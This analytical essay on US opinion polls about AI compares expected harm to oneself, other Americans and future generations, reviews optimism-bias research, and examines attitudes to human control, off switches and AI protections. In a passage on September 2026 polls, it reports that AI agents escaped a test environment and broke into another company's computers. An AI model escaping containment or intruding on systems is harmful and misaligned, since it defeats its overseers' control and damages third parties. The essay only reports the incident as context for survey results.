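The nearest comparison with the AIMS statement on future generations is YouGov's mid-August 2025 survey, which asked about AI's impact so far on several groups. 45% said it had been negative for the youngest generations, 44% for American society in general and 41% for the oldest generations. The margin of error was 3.8 points, so these differences are too small to show the AIMS order. But today's children are a poor substitute for people not yet born, and a question about AI's impact so far leaves out most of what people might fear for future generations.

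Quinnipiac's April 2025 poll found that 83% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI would reduce the youngest generation's ability to think for themselves. The figure was the same among adults born from 1997 onwards, so the concern was not limited to older people. The poll had no matching question about respondents' own ability to think, so it can't show that they worried more about the young than about themselves.

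In September 2026, several pollsters asked about harm to humanity as a whole. By then, Reuters notes, OpenAI had disclosed that some of its AI agents got out of a test environment that summer and broke into another firm's computers, and a researcher at the AI company Anthropic had just resigned over the danger AI might pose to humanity.

Quinnipiac found that 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could "potentially threaten human survival", including 38% who were very concerned. The question combined "could" with "potentially", so it was about as easy to agree with as the AIMS question. In March, when Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were about AI in general, 80% were concerned, again including 38% who were very concerned. The two questions differ, so the figures can't be used to measure change over time. But the similar results suggest that many respondents were expressing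 general unease about AI rather than a considered view of extinction risk.

A poll for the news outlet Politico asked more than 2,000 adults how likely it was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance, 17% were "almost certain" and 22% saw a very small risk or none. The poll asked about likelihood rather than fear, so these figures don't support the word "terrified" in that title, or "fear" in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), which seems to refer to the same poll. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes the result more accurately.

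CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Quinnipiac asked which of two dangers concerned people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents. A person can worry about both, but the results show that a high level of concern about harm to humanity isn't necessarily a fear of machines that disobey.

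Concern about AI looks much lower when polls ask people to compare it with other dangers. YouGov's mid-August 2025 survey asked respondents to select up to three likely causes of human extinction. Only 16% selected robots or AI, compared with 55% for nuclear war, 34% for climate change, 26% for a pandemic and 22% for an asteroid. Someone who sees a moderate chance that AI will destroy humanity could still rank three other dangers above it. A year of news could also explain some of the difference from the September 2026 polls, but these polls can't separate the effect of the news from the effect of the question.

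Pew's 2024 survey asked how likely AI was to cause major harm to humans in the next 20 years. Of those surveyed, 35% thought this extremely or very likely, and another 32% thought it somewhat likely.

Another reason polls on human survival can't replace the AIMS statement on future generations is that if AI destroyed humanity in the next few decades, most of today's respondents would die too. Strictly speaking, anyone who sees a real chance of that should also agree that AI may harm them personally. But a person who expects harm to future generations may think it will come after their own death. A high figure in a poll on human extinction is therefore not evidence that people expect the harm to fall on others.

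### What repeated questions show about change

The longest series is Pew's question on whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the share who were more concerned in each survey:

| Survey | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% |
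| December 2022 | 38% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% |
| August 2024 | 51% |
| June 2025 | 50% |
| June 2026 | 52% |

These figures help date the rise in perceived threat that AIMS measured between late 2021 and spring 2023. In Pew's December 2022 survey, which began about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, concern was almost the same as a year earlier. It rose by 14 points over the next seven or eight months. If perceived threat followed a similar path, most of its increase also came after the release. This is consistent with ChatGPT and the news that followed making people warier, though it doesn't rule out other causes. Pew's question also measures the balance between two feelings rather than expected harm, and its wording was slightly different in 2021.

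Since the summer of 2023, Pew's measure has barely moved, while several questions about specific harms have produced more negative answers:

| Repeated question | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good in day-to-day life (Quinnipiac) | 44%, Apr 2025 | 53%, Sept 2026 | +9 |
| More harm than good in education (Quinnipiac) | 54%, Apr 2025 | 64%, Mar 2026 | +10 |
| Fewer job opportunities for people (Quinnipiac) | 56%, Apr 2025 | 70%, Mar 2026 | +14 |
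| Own job may become obsolete, workers only (Quinnipiac) | 21%, Apr 2025 | 30%, Mar 2026 | +9 |
| Fewer jobs in the U.S. over 20 years (Pew) | 64%, Aug 2024 | 71%, June 2026 | +7 |
| Negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, Aug 2026 | 39%, Sept 2026 | +3 |

The two tables can both be right, because someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 can become far more concerned without changing their answer to Pew's question. The questions on specific harms could pick up people who were already uneasy about AI in general but only later came to expect it to affect jobs or their own lives. Workers' concern about their own jobs hardly changed between Quinnipiac's polls of May 2023 and April 2025, so the increase seems to have come in the following year.

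In Quinnipiac's polls, expected harm to oneself rose along with expected harm to others. From April 2025 to March 2026, the share of adults predicting fewer job opportunities grew by 14 points, and the share of workers concerned about their own jobs grew by 9. The difference between these increases is within sampling error, so it isn't clear that the gap between the two shares widened.

The 3-point increase in the Reuters/Ipsos poll is within sampling error for two polls of this size, although Reuters reports that 39% was the highest figure since the question was first asked in March. The September news about escaped agents and resignations also had no visible effect on answers to Quinnipiac's question about daily life, where 55% expected more harm in March and 53% did in September. People may have seen the news as a warning about humanity's future with little bearing on their daily lives.

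A national average can also hide changes within particular groups. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% for liberals and 44% for conservatives. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar divide between the parties in an Economist/YouGov poll from 18 to 21 September, with 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

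### Outside the United States

Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, report that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025, and that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries they looked at. The American percentages are therefore a poor guide to how many people elsewhere expect harm.

The self-other gap could be just as large in a country where fewer people are worried, or absent. Pew's comparison can't show which, because its question is about how people feel about AI in daily life and doesn't distinguish harm to themselves from harm to their compatriots.

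## Why people expect more harm to others than to themselves

Logic explains part of the gap between expected harm to others and to oneself. AIMS respondents live in the USA, so anyone who agrees that AI may harm them personally should also agree that it may harm people in the USA, but they can expect harm to people in the USA without expecting to be harmed themselves.

If everyone answered consistently, at least as many people would expect harm to people in the USA as expect harm to themselves. The gap would be the share who expected harm only to other Americans, about 12% of those with an opinion in 2023. A retired teacher who thinks AI will put call-centre workers out of work could be in this group because she has no job to lose, rather than because she is optimistic about her own prospects.

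*The AI Workplace* (Berman, Daly and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 767 knowledge workers by the consultancy Irrational Labs. Only 8% believed AI would replace them, while 14% believed it would replace their colleagues and 29% believed it would replace workers in other industries. Such a gap is possible, although *The AI Workplace* calls it "mathematically impossible". If AI were going to replace 8% of workers in every industry, and everyone knew who they were, 8% would expect to lose their own jobs and all of them could correctly say that AI would replace workers in other industries.

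Many Americans expected fewer jobs nationwide, while most workers felt secure in their own. These views are compatible, although a professor quoted by the Quinnipiac University Poll in April 2025 called the combination the "Workforce Paradox".

The same logic doesn't apply to future generations. A translator who loses her work to AI might expect her great-grandchildren to grow up in a world that has adjusted to it, so she could consistently agree that AI may harm her and disagree that it may harm them. More people expect harm to future generations because there is more time for something to go wrong and AI will probably be more capable.

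A longer time span alone can make the risk to future generations much higher than the risk to oneself. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance of an AI disaster that harms everyone alive. A 60-year-old who lives another 20 years has about an 18% chance of experiencing one (1 − 0.99²⁰), but the chance of one within 100 years is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the yearly risk grew as AI improved, the difference would probably be larger.

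In the Wisconsin survey of October 2025, the share who thought AI was risky for "the average American" was 10.6 points higher than the share who thought it was risky for themselves. Logic and time don't explain this gap, because a danger to the respondent doesn't imply a danger to the average American, and both live at the same time.

### Unrealistic optimism

Psychologists have long reported that people think bad things are less likely to happen to them than to others. Weinstein (1980), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, asked 258 college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with their classmates' chances. The events included owning a home, living past eighty, dropping out of college and having gum problems. On average, the students thought they were more likely than their classmates to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad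 ones.

Weinstein treated the group's result as evidence of bias because a whole class can't have a below-average chance of dropping out. Any one student could still have been right, since some people are less likely to drop out than others.

If the same bias explains the gap for AI, people should expect AI to help them more, and harm them less, than it does others. The polls are mixed. In Pew's February 2026 survey, more people expected a positive impact on themselves than on society, but in the Fox News poll that April, voters were less likely to say AI helped them than to say it helped people in general.

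A small study of jobs fits the Fox News result better. *Invulnerability bias in perceptions of artificial intelligence's future impact on employment* analyses answers from 201 people recruited through social media. They expected AI to affect other people's jobs more than their own, but only 31.8% expected its effect on their own job to be more positive than its effect on others'. They seem to have expected to be less affected by AI rather than to do better out of it. The sample is too small and too self-selected to show how common this view is among workers generally.

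### The statistical objection

In their critique *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, Harris and Hahn (2011) argue that people with no bias at all could produce Weinstein's results. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017) explain how in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, using the example of lung cancer, which about 6% of people in the UK get.

Imagine that everyone knows for certain whether they will get lung cancer. Researchers ask them to compare their risk with the average person's on the usual scale, from −3 ("much less likely") to +3 ("much more likely"). The 6% who will get it choose +3. The other 94% have no risk at all, but suppose they modestly choose −1. The average answer is then:

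0.06 × 3 + 0.94 × (−1) = −0.76

A researcher would take this negative average as evidence of optimism, even though everyone answered accurately. For the average to be zero, the future patients would have to choose a number almost 16 times as far from zero as everyone else's, but the scale stops at 3.

Small samples make the problem worse, because they are more likely to contain too few future patients than too many. If a sample of 100 contains 5 future patients instead of 6, the average falls to −0.80. People also tend to overestimate how common rare events are. Most have some evidence that they are at lower risk, such as a healthy family history, so they rate their own risk below an average they have overestimated.

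Rare good events can be used to test this. Wishful thinkers should rate themselves more likely than average to experience them, whereas under the statistical explanation people should rate themselves less likely, since most people will never experience a rare event, good or bad. Harris and colleagues asked 102 female students at Cardiff University about 40 events, on a scale from −5 to +5. The students rated themselves less likely than average to experience both the bad events (−0.32 on average) and the good ones (−0.46). For example, they put themselves below average for lung cancer (−1.21) and for a starting salary above £40,000 (−1.38).

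The students' estimates of each event's frequency explained 58% of the variation in the average ratings of the 40 events, and their views of its desirability explained none. Four further studies also found no optimism once the researchers controlled for these statistical effects.

Those who think the optimism bias is real have replied mostly with evidence from a different method, the belief update task. Participants estimate their chance of experiencing an event, see a figure for how often it happens to people like them, and estimate their chance again. Several studies found that people changed their estimates more after good news than after bad news. The task doesn't require people to compare themselves with the average person, so it avoids the lung cancer problem.

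Critics, including Harris and Hahn, answered in 2016 that this task had its own statistical flaw, and that participants looked pessimistic when the events were good. Marks and Baines (2017), in *Optimistic belief updating despite inclusion of positive life events*, object that the critics' good and bad news differed in size. For good events, bad news differed from people's first estimates by an average of 13.6 percentage points and good news by only 7.3, so people had more to correct after bad news. Marks and Baines tested 51 people with more evenly sized news and report that optimistic updating still appears when the task includes good events.

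That dispute is about how people react to new information. Even if the defenders are right, they haven't fixed the problems with comparing oneself to an average person, the method closer to the polls on AI.

The AI polls don't use Weinstein's scale, but unbiased answers to them could still produce a gap. Suppose a quarter of people face an 80% chance of serious harm from AI, the rest face a 10% chance, and everyone knows this. The average person's risk is 27.5%. If people call anything above 25% "very risky", a quarter will say AI is very risky for them and everyone will say it is very risky for the average person, which is a 75-point gap even though nobody is mistaken. If they reserve "very risky" for chances above 50%, a quarter will still say it of themselves but nobody will say it of the average person, so the gap reverses. A gap in percentages therefore can't show that people are too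 optimistic unless someone knows how the real risks are distributed.

### News reports and psychological distance

People learn about their own lives mostly from experience but about society mostly from the news. According to the impersonal impact hypothesis, which psychologists proposed in the 1980s and supported with three studies, news reports change people's views of how common or serious a problem is for society much more than their sense of their own risk. Someone who reads about layoffs at a software company may conclude that AI is destroying jobs without feeling less secure in her own.

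The AIMS results offer little support for the idea that news coverage explains the AI gap. Respondents reported more exposure to news and stories about AI in 2023 than in 2021. If that exposure caused the gap, expected harm to people in the USA should have risen more than expected personal harm, but it rose by 6 points while expected personal harm rose by 8. The difference between those increases could be chance, and many people had also tried AI themselves by 2023, which may have hidden an effect of the news.

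Psychological distance is another possible explanation. The psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed construal level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about things that seem less likely or more distant in time, space or social connection. People may find it easier to imagine AI damaging society in general than to imagine how it would affect their own daily lives. But the theory doesn't clearly predict that people will expect more harm to distant groups, because a distant danger can also seem less pressing.

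The results of a Polish survey are consistent with this explanation. Poland Insight's *AI Won't Replace Me* reports that a representative sample of Poles saw the least risk from AI for themselves and those close to them, more for someone in their city, more again for a fellow citizen, and the most for a person anywhere in the world. Brandsit's *AI will take everyone's job but mine* adds that this pattern held regardless of education or work experience, and that women saw more risk overall than men.

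However, each step outward also makes the group larger. If "someone in your city" means at least one person, the risk is higher than the risk to you. Even when a question is clearly about one typical member, people may estimate a higher risk for a larger group, as students did in experiments that asked about heart attacks among employees of fictional companies. The Polish survey can't separate the effect of distance from the effect of group size.

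UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 US adults into four groups in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected AI capable of replacing workers in many professions to arrive by 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth read nothing about timing. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about losing jobs, perhaps because people found it more believable. If closeness makes a threat feel personal, the 2026 group should have worried most, so the result counts against a simple version of the distance explanation, though only for distance in time.

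### What experience with AI does to the gap

The largest study of this gap among workers is Ford's *Substance or Spectacle?* (2026), which analyses answers that about 5,100 employed adults gave Pew from 12 to 18 December 2022. About 71% expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally over the next 20 years, and 40% expected a major impact on themselves. Ford treats these answers as "concern", but Pew asked about impact, so a nurse who expected AI to make her job much easier would count in both figures.

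Ford looks at whether the gap changes with experience of AI, accepting that its size can't show bias because nobody knows workers' true risks. If people discount their own risk because AI seems abstract, using it often should make the risk feel real and narrow the gap. If they discount it to reassure themselves, frequent users should notice AI's failures, conclude that it can't do their jobs, and show a wider gap. If the gap is a fixed habit of mind, how often people use AI should make no difference.

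| Share expecting a major impact on themselves | Less frequent AI users | Frequent AI users |
|---|---|---|
| Among those expecting a major impact on workers generally | 48.7% | 59.1% |
| Among everyone else | 8.6% | 8.8% |

People who used AI several times a day or more were about 10 percentage points more likely to think a major impact on workers would extend to themselves. Ford adjusted for industry, age, income, education and other characteristics, and concludes that familiarity makes the risk feel personal. In the Spanish study of 201 people, the gap between expected harm to others and to oneself was also smaller among people who knew more about AI and those in technology jobs.

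A simpler explanation for both results is that people who use AI a lot, or work in technology, may have jobs that AI is more likely to change, and may know it. Ford acknowledges that the data can't rule this out, and that workers who already connected AI with their jobs may have used it more for that reason.

Ford's picture of workers who have watched the tools "stumble, hallucinate" and improve also hardly fits the date of the survey. Pew asked these questions in December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, so few of the frequent users can have spent long working with a chatbot. And experience had not closed the gap, since even among frequent users who expected a major impact on workers, about four in ten didn't expect one on themselves.

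The gap also appears outside the US. Digital Watch's *Most workers see AI risk but not for themselves* reports a YouGov poll of more than 4,500 adults in the US, the UK, India and Brazil, conducted for the training company Udemy. In the UK, 70% were concerned about AI's impact on the economy and 39% about its effect on themselves. The economy includes everyone's jobs, prices and savings, so this comparison has the same problem as comparisons with "society".

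### The same gap for climate change

In April 2026, Yale University and George Mason University asked 1,068 American adults, recruited by random sampling, how much global warming would harm various groups. The share expecting at least a moderate amount of harm was 45% for themselves, 49% for their family, 51% for their community, 58% for people in the United States and 68% for future generations. It was 62% for people in developing countries and 64% for the world's poor. Most respondents don't belong to those last two groups, so counting harm to themselves as harm to the group can't explain the higher figures. These figures need not reflect bias, though, because poor people usually have less protection from droughts and floods.

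*Climate Change poll results*, from an earlier YouGov survey, gives the full range of answers for harm over the next 50 years, which makes it possible to compare AI and climate change at different thresholds:

| Danger and survey | Answer counted | Gap between self and people in the US | Gap between self and future generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, AIMS 2023 | "May be harmful" | 11.7 points | 16.0 points |
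| Climate, George Mason, Apr 2026 | At least a moderate amount | 13 points | 23 points |
| Climate, YouGov | At least a moderate amount | 20 points | – |
| Climate, YouGov | At least a small amount | 12 points | – |
| Climate, Verasight, Mar 2026 | At least a moderate amount | – | 14.6 points |
| Climate, Verasight, Mar 2026 | At least a little | – | 9.3 points |

For people in the US, the AI gap is about the same as the climate gap at the lowest threshold, the one closest to "may be harmful". For future generations, the AI gap is smaller than the gap George Mason found but larger than either of Verasight's. The two climate surveys were only a month apart but differ by more than 8 points at the same threshold, which is more than the 7 points between AIMS and George Mason, so these surveys don't show that the AI gap is larger or smaller than the climate gap. They do make it less likely that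 the gap comes from something specific to AI, such as science fiction about robots.

Some people may also expect less harm to themselves from climate change because they won't live to see much of it. In YouGov's December 2025 survey, 22% of American adults under 30 expected climate change to do them a large amount of harm in the next 50 years, compared with 14% of older adults. Other differences between the age groups, including politics, may also contribute to this gap.

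### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

A pollster could replace "people in the USA" with "an American of your age, sex and occupation". The gap should disappear if it comes from comparing one person with a large group, but remain if people believe they are safer than others like them.

If a survey asked for percentages, its results wouldn't depend on what people count as "very risky". In a large random sample, the average of people's own risks should match the risk to the average person, even if some people face much more risk than others. If people's estimates for themselves averaged 10% and their estimates for the average American averaged 20%, they would be underestimating their own risk, overestimating other people's, or both. Some of the difference could still come from people overestimating how common rare harms are, so the survey should also include common harms.

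A survey should also ask about rare and common benefits. Optimists would expect more than their share of both. If people instead give too little thought to other people's chances, they would expect less than their share of rare benefits, such as AI curing a disease they have, and more than their share of common ones, such as help with writing emails.

A survey could test whether time explains the higher figures for future generations by asking about harm by 2045 to the respondent and to a child born this year. Researchers could already use the public AIMS data to check whether the gap between self and future generations is wider among older respondents, as it should be if people are considering how long they have left to live.

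The climate surveys could test the impersonal impact hypothesis. In George Mason University's April 2026 survey, 39% of Americans came across global warming in the media at least monthly, down from a peak of 57% a few years earlier. If news mainly affects people's views of society, the harm they expect to people in the United States should have fallen more than the harm they expect to themselves.

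None of these comparisons would show whether people are right about their own risk. To test that, researchers would have to ask workers how likely they are to lose their jobs to AI within, say, five years, and then contact the same workers after that time to see how many did.

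## Whether people want AI to serve and obey humans

In the 2021 AIMS survey, 80% of people with an opinion agreed that robots/AIs should be subservient to humans. In 2026, other pollsters asked about control and decision-making instead, and found majorities of about the same size for human control. This may look like one opinion that pollsters have measured several times. But someone who wants control over AI could want any of four things, and it is possible to want one without the others. A self-driving car shows the difference:

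| What people may want | In a self-driving car | Survey questions that come closest |
|---|---|---|
| AI obeys instructions | The car goes where the passenger tells it to go | Whether AI should be "subservient" |
| Humans keep the final decision | The car asks the passenger before it changes route | Whether AI may decide alone on hiring, parole or lethal force |
| Humans can stop AI | The passenger has a button that halts the car | Whether the government should keep AI "under human control", which could also mean either of the above |
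| AI ranks below humans morally | In an emergency, the car wrecks itself to spare the passenger | Whether artificial beings always count for less than humans |

A passenger can want a self-driving car to follow her instructions and have a stop button without wanting to approve every turn. Obedience doesn't imply lower moral status either, since a private obeys a general but their lives count equally.

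The AIMS statement is closest to obedience, because a subservient person does what others want. But "subservient" also suggests low status, so some respondents may have been thinking of moral rank. Another AIMS statement, that humans have the right to use artificial beings however they want, goes further than ranking humans higher, because many people think dogs matter less than humans but would still deny an owner the right to beat one.

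### The AP-NORC poll

From 24 to 28 September 2026, the polling centre AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from a panel that it recruits by random sampling. People rated how important several goals should be in the government's approach to AI, including "keeping AI under human control". AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) and the Associated Press's own story, by Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, give these results:

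| Goal for the government | "Extremely" or "very" important | Party difference |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping AI under human control | About 8 in 10 | Similar in both parties |
| Protecting U.S. workers | About 8 in 10 | Similar in both parties |
| Minimising environmental harm | More than half | Higher among Democrats |
| Growing the U.S. economy | More than half | Higher among Republicans |
| Promoting technological innovation | About half | Similar in both parties |
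| Competing with China and other countries | Slightly under half | Higher among Republicans |

The spread of these answers suggests that people weren't simply calling every goal important. But someone could give top marks to both human control and innovation, so the poll can't show how much innovation people would give up for more control. "Human control" is also hard to oppose, because the implied alternative is AI that nobody controls.

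*Americans want to feel in control of AI*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, describes research in which voters choosing between two worries leaned towards economic disruption over AI falling out of human control.

The two worries can also overlap. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job, and that he could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. He also mentioned the film *Terminator* and said he could do nothing to control where AI was heading. A haulage company could fully control its driverless trucks and still put him out of work. People in his position may want to control what companies do with AI, which is different from wanting AI to obey those companies.

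AP-NORC also asked about the speed of AI development in the U.S., which 64% of adults thought was too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. Here the parties differed, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans choosing "too fast". The margins of error are 4.3 points for Democrats and 4.7 for Republicans, counting people who lean towards each party (AP-NORC, 2026). The margin for the 22-point difference is therefore about 6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Adults under 30 were also more worried about the pace than those aged 60 or over.

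Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) gives almost the same overall figure for February, 63%. But Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did. Among people who gave a view, 75% said "too quickly" in Pew's survey, against 65% in AP-NORC's. People who would have told Pew they weren't sure may have settled for "about right" when AP-NORC asked them, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that people became more relaxed between February and September.

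The gap between the parties was much smaller in an Economist/YouGov poll from 29 May to 1 June, in which 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly (YouGov, 2026). By the time AP-NORC published its results, leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown and President Trump had opposed one, saying it would give China an advantage. Some Republicans may have adopted his view. But the two polls used different samples and questions, so they are weak evidence that opinion changed over the summer.

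The parties differ less on whether humans should control AI than on whether it is developing too fast. This may be because people can support human control without taking a position on any policy, whereas agreeing that AI is developing too fast comes close to saying that somebody should slow it down.

### Who should make the final decision

Surveys about particular decisions are easier to interpret than surveys about control in general. Between 5 July and 1 August 2026, researchers led by a team at Rutgers University asked 5,154 adults about hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision in any of these without human supervision.

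Between 45% and 54% of respondents, depending on the decision, wanted no AI involvement at all. Only 34% would let AI assist with hiring without making the final call, and 26% would let it assist with parole. A large majority for "human control" can therefore include both people who want AI supervised and people who don't want it used. The Rutgers survey used an opt-in sample, so its exact shares are less certain than AP-NORC's, but only an enormous bias in who signed up could hide a majority for letting AI decide alone.

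If people reject AI decisions because they think AI makes mistakes, their support for human control should fall as AI improves. But better AI shouldn't change their minds if they believe that a person ought to be accountable for certain decisions. Three surveys provide some evidence about people's reasons.

In the Rutgers survey, 46% of adults had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, but fewer than 10% would let it decide alone on a matter such as parole. At least 36% therefore had that confidence and still wouldn't give AI the final say. General distrust of AI can't fully explain their answers, although someone might trust AI on most matters and still doubt that it can judge a prisoner.

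A similar majority favoured human judgement in military decisions. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed Americans on 25 February 2026 for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. In its *Flash Survey* (2026), 79% thought a person should always make the decision to use lethal force, including 81% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans. The word "always" suggests they would hold this view however good the technology became. But 75% also said AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. At least 54% agreed with both statements (79 + 75 − 100), and the poll can't show which reason mattered more to them.

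Quinnipiac University (2026) asked people in March what they would prefer if AI proved more accurate than humans at reading medical scans. Even then, 81% wanted both AI and a human, 14% wanted only a human and 3% wanted only AI. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, took this as a sign of how little people trust AI.

However, a patient who trusted AI completely might also ask for both. Suppose the AI misses 5% of tumours, a doctor misses 10%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Together they would miss only 0.5% (0.05 × 0.10), so a second opinion helps even when it comes from the less accurate of the two. The question also doesn't specify who decides when the AI and the doctor disagree, so it shows that people want a human involved but not that they want the human to make the final decision. The 14% who preferred a human alone, despite being told to assume that AI was more accurate,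 are better evidence that some people object to AI on principle or didn't believe the premise.

In Pew's August 2024 survey, 55% of US adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, as did 57% of the AI experts Pew surveyed separately. Wanting this personal control is different from wanting humans in general to control AI. If a bank uses AI to assess loans, its staff may already approve every decision, but customers still have no control and might want to opt out or know when AI is used. In the Rutgers survey, 76% thought companies should disclose when AI makes decisions about customers, which is consistent with people wanting this kind of control.

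AI companies disagreed publicly about how much decision-making to hand over to AI. Axios's *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, while leaders at Meta and OpenAI spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will.

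These poll results don't show whether people want AI to obey every order. The 79% in Morning Consult's survey who wanted a human to decide whether to use lethal force could still want an AI weapon to refuse an officer's order to fire on civilians. The weapon would be disobeying, but humans would still make the final decision to kill, because the weapon would only be declining to fire and would not stop anyone else from firing.

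### Stopping a system and stopping its development

Polls about stopping AI have mostly concerned its development. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove advanced AI safe. The Sentience Institute reported that 63% of respondents to the 2023 AIMS supplement supported banning artificial general intelligence smarter than humans.

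These results are weak evidence that people want an off switch. A pause or ban prevents companies from building a new system, whereas an off switch shuts down one that is already running. People who are sure that an off switch would work have less reason to support a ban, since the system could be turned off if it misbehaved. Others may support a ban because they expect a very capable AI to get around the switch.

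People can also support a pause without expecting one. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, a majority still believed that superhuman AI would be developed, although some expected technical limits or governments to prevent it. When asked who should determine how AI develops, respondents ranked international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations above technology companies.

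### Whether people expect control to succeed

In the AIMS supplement, 57.2% of respondents with an opinion agreed that "Humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems", according to *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024). The survey also asked whether people trusted an AI's creators to control "all current and future versions" of it, and only 27% did.

Like other agreement shares in *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023), the 57.2% for humanity's ability to control AI is a share of people with an opinion, while the 27% for AI companies is a share of all respondents. The 30-point difference therefore doesn't mean that people have more than twice as much faith in humanity as in AI companies. If a tenth of respondents had no opinion about humanity's ability to control AI, about 51% of all respondents agreed.

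The question about creators also sets a much higher standard, because a company would have to control every version of its AI it will ever make, including copies that other people have altered or stolen. A person could reasonably doubt that a company can do this and still expect governments, courts and rival companies together to keep AI under control.

Agreement with the statement about humanity may also be inflated. In the same supplement, about 48% agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. Ignoring differences in who had no opinion, at least 5% must have agreed with both statements (57 + 48 − 100). Both could be true if people used AI they control to destroy themselves, but it's doubtful that everyone who agreed with both had thought of that, and some probably agreed with whatever they read.

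Only 23% of survey respondents trusted the creators of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to put safety over profits. Respondents also had low trust in governments, and there was little sign that they expected governments to make up for companies' failings. Pauketat and colleagues found that respondents still wanted governments to regulate AI.

More recent polls suggest that these doubts persist. From 13 to 15 May 2026, CBS News (2026) asked people what AI companies were trying to achieve by encouraging people to use AI. 78% thought companies wanted to give themselves more power, and 78% thought they wanted to replace human workers. Most people also thought companies had better aims, such as scientific and medical advances (71%). CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that majorities in every age group and education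 level doubted government policy, although Republicans were split.

In AP-NORC's poll, about eight in ten adults wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority. But 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more. So at least about 19% of adults wanted the government to prioritise human control but trusted neither party to handle AI well (80 + 39 − 100).

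Many of the 78% who suspect AI companies of seeking power might still worry if those companies had perfect control over their systems, even though AI would then literally be under human control. AP-NORC's question doesn't specify which humans should have control, so the answers don't show whether respondents want the public to have it or would be content for the companies to have it.

The difference between the 57% who expected humans to stay in control of AI in 2023 and the 80% who wanted this in 2026 doesn't reliably measure a gap between hope and expectation. Different people answered in each year, and the questions measured different things. Someone confident that humans will stay in control might even rate it a lower priority for the government, since there would be less to do.

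### Can a servant have protections?

In the 2021 AIMS survey, 80% of respondents with an opinion wanted AI to be subservient to humans. This seems incompatible with other answers in the survey, where 75% agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect and 37% supported giving them legal rights.

Many respondents must have agreed with both subservience and respect. About 69% of all respondents agreed with subservience. Among those with an opinion on respect, 75% agreed with it, so even if as many as 20% of respondents had no opinion, 60% of the whole sample agreed. At least 29% would then have agreed with both (69 + 60 − 100). The same reasoning doesn't guarantee any overlap between subservience and legal rights, because far fewer people supported rights.

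One explanation is that people were asked about subservience for robots/AIs in general, but about respect and legal rights for sentient ones. A person might want an ordinary computer program to do as it's told and still think that a being capable of suffering deserves better. But the 2023 supplement omitted the word "sentient", and majorities still agreed that AIs deserve respect and that torturing them is wrong. So people's concern for AI didn't depend entirely on being told it could suffer. They may also have objected to torture because of what it shows about the torturer.

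The protections people supported in 2021 suggest a better explanation, which is that many respondents wanted to protect AIs from cruelty but were less troubled by people altering them or making them work. Agreement was highest, at 82%, for protecting sentient AIs from people who enjoy hurting them. Pauketat and colleagues found more support for safeguards in research on sentient AIs than for the view that reprogramming them without their consent is wrong. They also found more support for banning the development of AI sentience than for banning the use of sentient AIs for labour without their consent.

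That is a familiar way to treat a servant or working animal. A guide dog has to obey, and nobody asks whether it consents to the job, but the law punishes an owner who tortures it. Even legal rights needn't conflict with obedience, since employees follow their manager's instructions and still have rights against the company. Another possible reason fewer people supported the ban on labour without consent, the researchers suggest, is that people may not think consent applies to AI.

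The two AIMS statements on moral rank and use could show how many people see AI as a servant with protections. Combining the answers gives four possible views of a subservient AI:

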